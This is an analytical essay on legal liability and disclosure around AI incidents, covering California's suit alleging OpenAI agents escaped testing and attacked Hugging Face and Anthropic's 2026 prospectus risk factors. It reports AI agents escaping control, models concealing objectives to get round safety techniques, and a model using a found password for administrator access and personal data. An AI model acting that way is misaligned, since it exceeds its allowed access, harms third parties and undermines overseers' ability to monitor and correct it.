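| A November finding that more capable models are harder to supervise | The danger may grow | Every developer faces this |
| Current and former employees' warning of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control | People inside saw the danger | They may not have been speaking for OpenAI |

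Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) describes the claim about the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's safety policy. The October and November reports appear in Boone's Associated Press story, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

OpenAI's admission that it learned of the attack from the victim could help both sides. It suggests that nobody was watching closely, but also that nobody at OpenAI knew about the attack and chose to ignore it. The state alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. Whether OpenAI ignored the signs or missed them would matter a great deal in a claim for punitive damages, because a company cannot consciously disregard something it has missed, but it matters less for an order to make testing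 safer.

OpenAI's count of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control is probably the most important admission in the case. OpenAI gave it to investigators who could demand the records behind it, so it had little reason to exaggerate. But outsiders do not know what OpenAI counted as losing control. Some incidents may have been serious break-ins and others brief use of a forbidden website. According to Xinhua, the state says OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of them, which leaves more than 50 that outsiders cannot assess. In early October Altman had said that more disclosures were coming but that none would be as severe as the incidents already public (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models*). The state's lawyers will presumably want to check whether that is true.

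OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He said the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions or goals. In the remarks Boone quoted, he did not dispute the figure of 80. OpenAI had earlier promised more isolated test environments and tighter limits on internet access.

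Pusateri's point helps OpenAI argue that it was no more careless than its rivals. It also helps the state argue foreseeability, since OpenAI should have expected a problem that every lab has identified. And a court may find it unreasonable to test dangerous models in insecure environments even if the whole industry does so.

### How an admission exposes an earlier assurance

Under the state's theory of deception, a later admission can turn an earlier assurance into evidence of wrongdoing. Suppose a company says in March that it continuously monitors its experiments, then concedes in August that nobody was watching some of them. The admission suggests that the March statement was false, but the plaintiff still has to show that some experiments were already unmonitored in March. If the monitoring worked then and broke in June, the company may have been careless, but its original statement was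 true.

California makes this kind of argument about monitoring. According to Arntz, the state alleges that OpenAI promised continuous monitoring but did not check its models' written reasoning in real time in the relevant training and evaluation environments. A reader of the promise might reasonably have assumed that a person or system was checking in time to stop an attack. OpenAI may reply that it never promised this kind of monitoring, so the outcome could depend on a few words in a policy document.

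The assurances could also cost OpenAI far more than the incidents. The penalty is up to $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as a violation by both defendants, the maximum would be 80 × 2 × $2,500, or $400,000. But courts can instead count each time a company misled someone. If a million people had received a misleading assurance (a hypothetical figure), the maximum would be 1,000,000 × 2 × $2,500, or $5 billion. A judge could set a much smaller penalty, but in 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson, counting each of its misleading communications about pelvic mesh implants separately.

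Other states are making similar claims about ChatGPT. Eight attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, mainly alleging that it made unfounded claims of safety. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that they cite the company's admissions about the Hugging Face attack, and that Iowa brings a separate claim over the testing of autonomous agents. The attorneys general also accuse OpenAI of failing to provide the computing power it pledged for safety research. That accusation may be harder to prove than it sounds, because OpenAI made the pledge in 2023 and has until July 2027 to fulfil it.

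### Why extinction warnings prove little about an injury

California opens its complaint with OpenAI's statements about cyberattacks and testing, not Altman's remarks about extinction. The same month, Public Citizen and three other organisations sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and two SpaceX companies, accusing them of developing AI that they cannot control. By contrast, their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), written by Platkin LLP and other lawyers, cites Altman's 2015 remark, Amodei's 25% estimate, Musk's comparison of AI to "summoning the demon" and a warning to investors in Anthropic's prospectus. It also cites Altman's 2016 statement that he was preparing for survival in case AI attacked.

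The plaintiffs cite recent incidents as well as extinction warnings, but the warnings do little to help them meet one of the law's requirements. Since 2004, private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law have had to show that the practice cost them money or property, and a forecast of catastrophe does not show such a loss. An organisation can sometimes qualify by showing that it diverted resources to deal with the practice. Attorneys general do not have to meet this requirement.

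The Raines would have difficulty showing that Altman's warnings about extinction are relevant. He would have given them whether or not ChatGPT's safeguards weakened in long conversations, so they are almost no evidence that OpenAI knew of that weakness. They concern a different system, kind of harm and chain of causes. A judge may also exclude evidence that is much more likely to prejudice a jury than to inform it, and jurors who hear that Altman warned of extinction may want to punish him for that.

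A woman suing over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman, so she has to connect it to a particular crime. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI replied that it had no way of knowing his plans and no legal duty to give a warning that might have stopped him. The harm could be foreseeable even if OpenAI did not predict that crime on that day, but a statement like "AI might kill everyone" is much too general to show that it was. An internal report that ChatGPT tended to encourage people who described violent plans would come close to showing it.

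Extinction warnings can still have a modest role in court. If OpenAI argued that nobody could have imagined AI systems acting against their developers' wishes, a lawyer could cite ten years of statements from the company and its leader. The warnings might also persuade a judge that greater care was reasonable, since people who think a technology may be catastrophic have less excuse for testing it casually.

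### Whether liability punishes candour

If plaintiffs can quote a company's admissions against it, its lawyers may tell it to stop making them. OpenAI's recent experience gives that advice some support. In September 2025 Bonta said he was "encouraged" by a talk with Altman about the Raine suit and chatbots' effects on children (Bloomberg Law, *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms*, 2025). A year later OpenAI began publishing incidents under a new disclosure framework, starting with six cases (Forlini, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, 2026). Two months later Bonta sued and made the disclosures part of his case.

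But he is suing over the testing and the assurances, and accuses OpenAI of disclosing too little. He had opened an investigation in September and served a subpoena on the 30th. The state says it received mainly public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. If the state is right, partial candour is risky for other companies too, and they could respond by saying more or by saying nothing.

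Silence helps a company only if the facts stay hidden. Suppose, using invented figures, that disclosing a fault would cost $100 million in damages, and that hiding it would cost $400 million if it came out, because a jury would add punitive damages. Hiding the fault would then cost less on average only if the chance of discovery were below 100 ÷ 400, or 25%. In the Hugging Face case the chance was close to 100%, because the victim knew about the attack before OpenAI did. Disappointing results from an internal test of how ChatGPT behaves in long conversations would be easier to hide, although a lawsuit or a former employee could reveal them. Companies also don't always have a choice, because state AI safety laws require them to report some serious incidents.

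Evidence from hospitals suggests that admitting fault doesn't have to lead to more lawsuits. In 2001 the University of Michigan's health system began admitting medical errors to patients and offering compensation when it was at fault. Allen Kachalia and colleagues found in a 2010 study that lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75 a month for every 100,000 patient visits. Claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan, so the policy may explain only part of the drop. A hospital that offers money to one patient is also in a different position from a company facing an attorney general.

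California law already generally prevents plaintiffs from using repairs made after an accident to prove negligence, because companies might otherwise leave a danger in place to avoid looking guilty. So OpenAI's plan to strengthen safeguards in long conversations should not count as proof that it was negligent. But the rule does not apply to strict product liability claims, which the Raines have also made, and many courts admit evidence of the investigation that led to a repair even when they exclude the repair itself.

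Liability probably discourages specific admissions more than general warnings. An executive who says that AI might end civilisation gives an injured user little to use in court. If he says that a particular safeguard fails after a long conversation, he may give her lawyer evidence the case needs. The specific admission is far more useful to users, researchers and regulators, but companies have a legal reason to prefer the general warning.

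Aviation offers a partial answer, since federal law bars the US National Transportation Safety Board's crash reports from damages suits. Airlines remain liable, and victims' lawyers can use the factual records the Board's investigators collect, but they have to prove fault without its conclusions. Congress could give similar protection to independent investigations of AI incidents. That protection should not cover the underlying test results or the company's public assurances, because families like the Raines may have no other way to learn what the company knew.

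## Anthropic's 2026 prospectus and the risk of extinction

A company that admits a danger may give evidence to the people it injures, but when it sells shares to the public, it can lose far more by omitting one. Anthropic faced this pressure to disclose when it filed a registration statement, or S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on 26 October 2026. The S-1 contains the prospectus, which describes what investors are buying. Anthropic had sent the SEC a confidential draft on 1 June, more than three months before Amodei and Hubinger issued their warnings in September.

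That month, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) called the end of civilisation "a doozy of a risk factor" and wondered how the lawyers would word it. They used one sentence, which ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes. It begins "Concerns have been raised" and attributes them to people inside Anthropic as well as outside researchers, regulators and others. The concern is that sufficiently advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" without appropriate safeguards. In that sentence, Anthropic gives no probability and does not say whether the company shares the concern.

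### What Anthropic told investors

In an Axios report, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, Mills (2026) puts the length of Anthropic's risk factors at about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. This comparison makes Anthropic look more unusual than it is, because Meta's filing dates from 2012, when the company went public as Facebook. Quantinuum, a quantum computing company, used 50,400 words. Much of Anthropic's list concerns ordinary matters such as staff, debts and regulation. In a Chinese analysis of the filing, *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股*, 虎嗅网 (2026) counts nine risk factors about safety, six of them about AI itself.

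Anthropic was more definite about alignment than about extinction. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company as saying that its models write "a large and growing share of our code" and increasingly do its research, including safety research. A misaligned model could therefore undermine the work meant to make its successors safe. Anthropic added that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, partly by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". These admissions are more useful than the sentence about extinction because they describe the company's current work, which outside evaluators can examine.

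Anthropic changed the text on AI that improves itself twice before the sale. Its safety policy has a threshold for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. In an amendment on 2 November, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026) reports that Anthropic also admitted it had once been slow to notice that its research had sped up greatly. The company said it did not intend to let Claude design frontier models without meaningful human supervision, even if that became possible.

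Eight days later, Anthropic told investors it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models". Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the safety document for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, said that this model had not met it. Both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other about where the company's research is heading. But outsiders can't easily check a judgement based on expected models. IT之家 adds that sceptics see an S-1 as partly promotional, and a company that says it is close to self-improving AI may attract as many investors as it deters.

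Anthropic also listed Amodei's reputation as a business risk, according to Nolan, along with its dispute with the Pentagon, which it said could cause "significant reputational harm" however the court case ends. A federal district court found in August that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, although in September an appeals panel upheld the Pentagon's designation of the company as a supply-chain risk. Speaking out has therefore done Anthropic some harm, but the dispute began over its refusal to allow certain military and surveillance uses of Claude, not over its warnings about extinction.

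### Why over-warning is cheap

SEC rules require a company to describe the material factors that make its shares risky. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. For events that may never happen, the Supreme Court said in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that courts should weigh the probability against the size of the effect. Extinction would wipe out any investment, so even a small chance of it might be material.

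Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 enforces the rule by letting anyone who bought the registered shares sue if the registration statement misstated a material fact, or omitted one that the rules required or that readers needed to avoid being misled. Buyers do not have to prove intent to deceive. Directors, underwriters and the officers who signed can defend themselves by showing that they investigated with reasonable care, but the company cannot use this defence.

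Suppose Anthropic had hidden a serious incident, and its shares fell from the $83 offering price to $60 when the news came out. Anthropic sold 1.127 billion shares, so buyers could claim up to 1.127 billion × $23, or about $26 billion, minus any part of the fall that Anthropic could prove had another cause.

Listing a risk reduces this exposure. In 1993 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a suit by investors in bonds for Donald Trump's Taj Mahal casino, because the prospectus had warned them specifically that the casino might not earn enough to pay its debts. Investors cannot recover money because a prospectus included an unnecessary warning, and one more sentence among 69,800 words will put off very few buyers.

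The law penalizes a company for omitting a danger from its prospectus or giving false reassurance, but it does little to discourage exaggeration. A September commentary on the website The State of AI was therefore only half right when it argued that Anthropic had been able to discuss extinction with unusually few consequences, and that this would change once the company had to write about it in a document that its officers and directors sign. In a prospectus, a reassurance is better evidence of what the company believes than a warning is, while one would expect the opposite in an interview.

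Still, companies do not automatically warn of extinction. SpaceX, which owns xAI, sold shares to the public in June, and its founder puts the chance that AI "goes bad" at 10–20%. Yet Mills describes Anthropic as the first company in modern history to go to such existential extremes, which suggests that SpaceX's prospectus contained no comparable warning. Anthropic's choice is therefore slight evidence that it takes the danger more seriously than other companies do, or that its employees had made the subject impossible to leave out.

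Section 11 gives a company little reason to mention extinction, because no shareholder would survive to sue, but much more reason to mention smaller disasters. Anthropic warned that a catastrophe might cost more than the insurance industry could cover. A shareholder who paid $83 can lose no more than that, however many people the disaster harms, so a prospectus is a poor guide to how much danger the public faces.

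### Why forecasts get less protection in a first sale

In 1995 Congress created a safe harbour that protects many companies from private suits over forecasts that turn out wrong. A forecast can qualify if it comes with meaningful warnings, or if the plaintiff cannot prove that the speaker knew it was false. Congress excluded forecasts made in initial public offerings. The usual explanation is that a company going public has no history of public reports to help investors judge its forecasts, while its owners have a strong motive to talk up the share price.

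That matters for Anthropic because it made very large promises. *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology* (Turner, 2026) quotes the founders' letter as saying that AI could cure cancer, Alzheimer's disease and heart disease. Without the safe harbour, Anthropic has to rely more on an older doctrine developed by judges, under which specific warnings can keep an optimistic forecast from misleading anyone. This is the doctrine that defeated the Taj Mahal investors. It gave Anthropic's lawyers a reason to describe in detail the risks the company fears.

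### Risks that have already happened

A warning protects a company much less if the event it warns of has already occurred. In March 2018 Google discovered that a fault in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data for about three years. An internal memo said that disclosing the fault would attract regulators. Google's parent company, Alphabet, then told investors in two quarterly reports that its risk factors had not materially changed, although these described privacy failures as things that might happen. In 2021 the federal appeals court for the western states let the shareholders' main claims over those reports go ahead, and Alphabet later agreed to pay $350 million to settle.

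Facebook told investors that improper access to users' data could hurt its business when it already knew that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had misused such data. The same court let a shareholder suit over this proceed in 2023, and the Supreme Court heard Facebook's appeal the next year but dismissed it without deciding the question. In both cases, the court decided only that the shareholders' allegations were good enough for the suit to continue, and some other courts have been more lenient toward companies. Both cases also arose under a law that requires proof of intent or recklessness, while a plaintiff suing under Section 11 would have less to prove.

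Anthropic's lawyers seem to have learned from these cases. The company wrote that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented", not just that they might be. It also disclosed that its models had broken into systems during security tests. In one test, according to Mills, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, changed system settings and accessed someone's personal information.

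Mills also reports that Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. This sounds more comforting than the company's September finding that Mythos 5 largely ignored signs that a network was real, but both statements can be true because a model can stick to its task and still attack a real company. The reassurance deserves more weight in a prospectus than in a blog post because Anthropic could be liable if its own records contradicted it.

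The law therefore improves admissions most when they concern specific past events. It cannot do the same for admissions about extinction, because there are no past cases to disclose.

### Why companies volunteer bad news

In "Why Firms Voluntarily Disclose Bad News" (1994), the accounting researcher Douglas Skinner studied 93 companies on the Nasdaq exchange between 1981 and 1990. They gave investors early news of their earnings about once for every ten quarterly announcements. But they gave advance warning of about 25% of the announcements that contained a large negative surprise, and of less than 10% of the others.

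Skinner suggested two reasons why companies disclose bad news early. Shareholders tend to sue after a sudden fall in the share price, and a company that has already warned them is easier to defend. Managers also want a reputation for candour among analysts and fund managers, who may stop following a company that hides its problems.

Companies also usually gave good news as a figure or range for the year's earnings, and bad news as a statement without numbers about the current quarter. Similarly, the amended accounts in Anthropic's filing give third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion, but the sentence on extinction has no figure, although Amodei has given one in public.

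Skinner's findings apply only partly here. Bad earnings come out within weeks whether or not managers speak, so managers benefit from disclosing them first. A company faces no such deadline for revealing how likely it thinks extinction is. About three-quarters of the large negative surprises also came without any warning, so even managers with a strong fear of lawsuits leave a lot undisclosed. The reputational motive fits Anthropic better. The company markets itself partly on safety and had spent years talking about the danger, so an S-1 that left it out would have looked evasive.

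### The prospectus beside the September warnings

Amodei published his call for a slowdown while the SEC had Anthropic's draft prospectus. The law restricts what a company may say in public while it prepares to sell shares. In 2004, Google had to add to its prospectus an interview its founders had given to Playboy. An essay about a product's dangers is unlikely to increase demand for shares, but investors could compare Amodei's essay with the filing.

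| Point | Amodei, September | Hubinger, September | Prospectus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | Within 6–12 months, a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the internet | More than a 10% chance of extinction within a decade | "Concerns have been raised"; no probability |
| Remedy | Outside evaluators, then agreements among democracies, then global ones | Anthropic has no plan for controlling superintelligence | A safety policy and roadmap; safeguards that Anthropic calls incomplete |
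| Slowing down | The whole industry must do it; Anthropic promised only the evaluators on its own | Backed a colleague who had resigned in protest | The same position as Amodei's, by Mowshowitz's reading |

The prospectus differs most from Amodei's public statements on how likely extinction is. Nolan reports that Amodei puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10–25%, and in *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) he wrote that "we are considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023". A reader could not tell from the prospectus's phrase "concerns have been raised" that the chief executive was one of the people raising them.

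The texts are much closer on the causes of danger. Amodei feared in September that AI's progress could outpace developers' ability to control it, and Anthropic warned investors of almost the same thing. But the texts describe the consequences quite differently. Amodei wrote of hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, quotes the filing on "safety incidents, regulatory intervention, or reputational harm".

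Hubinger's admission is the hardest to find in the filing. Having no plan for controlling a far more capable model is a bigger problem than an incomplete safeguard on a current one. An investor would struggle to claim that Anthropic had hidden the admission, since Hubinger's post was already public, but someone who read only the prospectus would have learned less about it than someone who read the news.

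Anthropic explained to investors why slowing down would be difficult. It said that its success depends largely on having the best frontier models. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) puts the company's computing commitments at $895.4 billion, about thirteen years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Some of the contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand, so Anthropic would still have to pay if it delayed its products.

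Shareholders cannot force the founders to hurry. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders' company holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake can elect a majority of the board. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also balance its shareholders' financial interests against the long-term benefit of humanity. Pressure from shareholders will therefore be a weak excuse if Anthropic fails to slow down when it thinks it should.

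### Whether the company or its lawyers set the tone

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic played the danger down. He complains that the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and mostly treats alignment as an ordinary technical problem. In his view, the company wants credit for a grand mission while sounding as normal as possible. He adds that Anthropic understates how much it would give up for safety, and that its core business plan centers on the self-improving AI that Amodei had warned about in mid-September.

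Lawyers' caution is a good explanation for the wording. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that an opinion in a registration statement can mislead investors if the company does not hold it or omits important facts about its basis. If Anthropic had written "we believe", it would have had to settle on one belief, although Hubinger and Amodei sound very different. Saying that concerns have been raised avoids this problem because nobody can dispute it.

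The lawyers also had to consider that injured people can quote the prospectus in court. Securities lawyers want the document to disclose the danger, while lawyers who defend against injury claims would rather nobody at the company admitted believing in it. The passive voice satisfies both groups because it can describe the danger without saying who believes in it.

Anthropic's prospectus presents human extinction as a threat to the company's results because SEC rules require companies to explain how each risk affects them or their shares.

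None of this explains why Anthropic would understate its willingness to slow down. Investors care about delays, so cautious lawyers should have stressed that safety might delay products. Mowshowitz concluded from the October filing that admitting evaluators was the only step Anthropic would take alone to pace itself. Yet on 30 November, ten days after the sale closed, Amodei announced the delay to the next model and the 14-day wait.

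Anthropic may have decided this after the SEC cleared the filing on 18 November. If it had decided earlier and left the decision out of the filing, buyers might have had grounds for complaint, but they would have had no loss to claim because the shares rose on the news. Either way, the October text was a poor guide to what the company did next, and Mowshowitz's criticism is strongest on this point. It is weaker on alignment, because he wrote it before the two November amendments, in which Anthropic was franker about AI speeding up its research.

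The founders' letter does not settle the argument. In the passages that Ortutay and Turner quote, the founders mention misuse, cyberattacks and biological weapons, and say that anything so powerful "can be used for ill as well as good", which is much milder than Amodei's September essay. Founders usually have more freedom in such a letter than in the risk factors, but the letter is part of the prospectus and carries the same liability, so the lawyers will have reviewed it too.

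### How investors responded

The warnings did not deter buyers. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) reports that Anthropic sold its shares at $83, above the planned $70–78. That price valued the company at $1.5 trillion, up from $965 billion in May, according to AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the offering raised a record $81.3 billion, more than SpaceX's $75 billion.

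Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November at $111.50, which briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). They closed just above $97, 17% over the offering price, on a day when US stock indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Anthropic completed the sale on 20 November (Anthropic, 2026). The underwriters had used their full option to buy extra shares, which brought the total to about $93.5 billion at the offering price.

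Investors' willingness to buy shares does not show that they think extinction is unlikely, because cash would be as useless to them as shares if they were dead. Suppose, with invented figures, that a buyer expects an $83 share to be worth $100 in a year if humanity survives, and could otherwise keep the $83 in cash. If the chance of extinction is p, the share is worth (1 − p) × $100 to him on average and the cash is worth (1 − p) × $83. The share is the better choice whether p is 1% or 25%.

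Unlike extinction, a smaller disaster, such as a cyberattack caused by Claude that bankrupted Anthropic, would leave people who had kept their money in the bank better off than shareholders. The high share price therefore suggests that investors did not expect such a disaster soon, or expected profits large enough to justify the risk.
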